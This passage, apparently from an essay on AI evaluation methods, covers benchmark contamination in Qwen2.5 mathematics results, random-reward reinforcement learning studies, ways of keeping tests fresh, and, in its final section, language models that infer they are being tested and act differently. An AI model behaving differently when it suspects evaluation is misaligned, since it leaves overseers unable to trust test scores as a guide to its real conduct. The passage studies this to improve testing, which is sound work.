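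They demonstrated this with tile coding, a method that divides measurements such as position and speed into cells and learns a value for each cell. The designer normally has to specify the range of these measurements. One version worked out the range itself, another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a third was given the correct range for each environment. The researchers tried 3,024 combinations of settings for each version on 25 sampled environments, then tested each version's best combination on 100 others. In all three families of tasks, the version that worked out the range clearly beat the one with the fixed range and roughly matched the one given the correct range.

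On a single environment, a designer could have found the range by trial and error, so the ability to adapt would have looked useless. Whiteson and colleagues say they designed the families to favour the adaptive version. The result therefore shows what this kind of test can detect, but gives little evidence of how useful the adaptive version is elsewhere.

Procgen tests agents on newly sampled levels, but researchers have used the same 16 games since 2019. An algorithm can therefore be well tuned to those games even if every test level is new.

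### Memorised mathematics problems

Test problems can get into a language model more directly, through its pretraining text. This is called contamination. In 2025 it cast doubt on several studies which had found that reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little or nothing for Llama models.

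In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue. A model that has never seen a problem will rarely guess the exact wording of the rest. The table shows how often each model reproduced it exactly.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
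| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

When shown only the first 60% of each question, the Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench, a newer test set. This is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the MATH-500 problems.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each with 5 or 10 steps, to test whether memory also explained the gains from random rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The researchers concluded that random rewards had raised the MATH-500 scores by getting the model to recall answers from its training data.

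That conclusion is less certain than the memorisation itself, because being new is not the only way long arithmetic differs from MATH-500. The arithmetic experiments also gave partial credit for nearly right answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account, and reports a similar but weaker pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) disputes it, and attributes the results instead to how good the model already is at the task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that such conflicting findings show how little researchers understand about this kind of training.

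*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. The study used synthetic arithmetic problems and versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 13.7 percentage points, averaged across 16 runs, after training on its own answers with random rewards.

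In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. They suggest that the training helps the model use abilities it already has.

The 68.5% needs the same caution as the best score among the 1,000 guessers. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, but picking the best run by its test score uses that information. The average gain of 13.7 points avoids this problem and is still large enough to count against memorised answers as the only explanation.

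A study that claims reinforcement learning has taught a model mathematics should therefore compare its results with those from a run with random rewards, just as a game score should be compared with random play. Wu and colleagues also recommend using uncontaminated problems and, where possible, several families of models. Testers cannot rely on detecting contamination afterwards, since *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that it becomes harder to detect after reinforcement learning.

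### Keeping a test fresh

The most obvious defence is to keep the test secret. This prevents developers from training on the tasks, but every score they receive still reveals a little about the test. Testing a commercial model may also mean sending the tasks to the company that runs it. Whiteson and colleagues point out that a secret test needs a neutral third party whom everyone trusts. They thought this was feasible for a single competition but probably not for comparing agents over many years, because the tasks would have to stay hidden throughout.

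Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a test is valid. If everything about it is secret, they have to trust its designers to find wrong answers, unintended shortcuts and tasks that are unfair for reasons irrelevant to what is being tested. Because researchers had access to the Animal-AI tasks, they could show that its version of string-pulling was awkward even for children. OpenAI could use the public ARC-AGI-3 games to show how much the standard harness was holding its model back.

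Generating new tasks for each test avoids most of this conflict. The designers can publish the generator for anyone to inspect, and nobody can memorise tasks that do not exist yet. Developers can still train on any number of tasks from a public generator, however. That is fair if the generator covers everything the test is meant to measure, but few generators do. For instance, new arithmetic problems are easy to generate but cannot replace a varied set of competition problems.

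Another option is to keep a test secret while it is in use and then publish it, as the organisers of the Animal-AI competition did. Outsiders can then examine the tasks, though only after the results have come out. The next competition needs a new set, which may be harder or easier than the old one. The ImageNet study showed that scores can shift by more than ten points even when researchers try to reproduce the original test closely. To measure progress, the organisers would have to run some of the old agents on the new tasks.

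ARC-AGI-3 has hidden games and a public set for practice. Outsiders can learn what the test is like from the public games, and developers can use them to fix problems with their software. But scores on the public games are weak evidence of how an agent will do on the hidden ones.

For most purposes, it works best to combine a public practice set with a hidden test that gives developers little feedback, and to publish the hidden tasks once they are retired. Where a good task generator exists, new tasks are better than hidden ones because they do not have to be kept secret.

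### When a model recognises the test

A language model may infer from signs of artificiality that it is being tested, and act differently as a result. The test score then measures how the model behaves when it infers that it is being tested, which may not be how it behaves in normal use. None of these defences addresses this problem. Tests of image classifiers never had it, because a digit reader gives the same answer to the same image whether the image comes from a test or from an envelope at the post office.

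Testers have begun to measure directly whether models can tell tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute places models in simulated work at an AI company and also examines whether they can make this distinction.

To judge whether a test score can be trusted, testers need to know how often the model suspects it is being tested, both during the test and in ordinary use, and whether that suspicion changes its behaviour. If a model suspected a test in 90% of test cases, that figure alone would not show that it behaved differently as a result. The figure would also matter less if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, because the two settings would then be alike in this respect.
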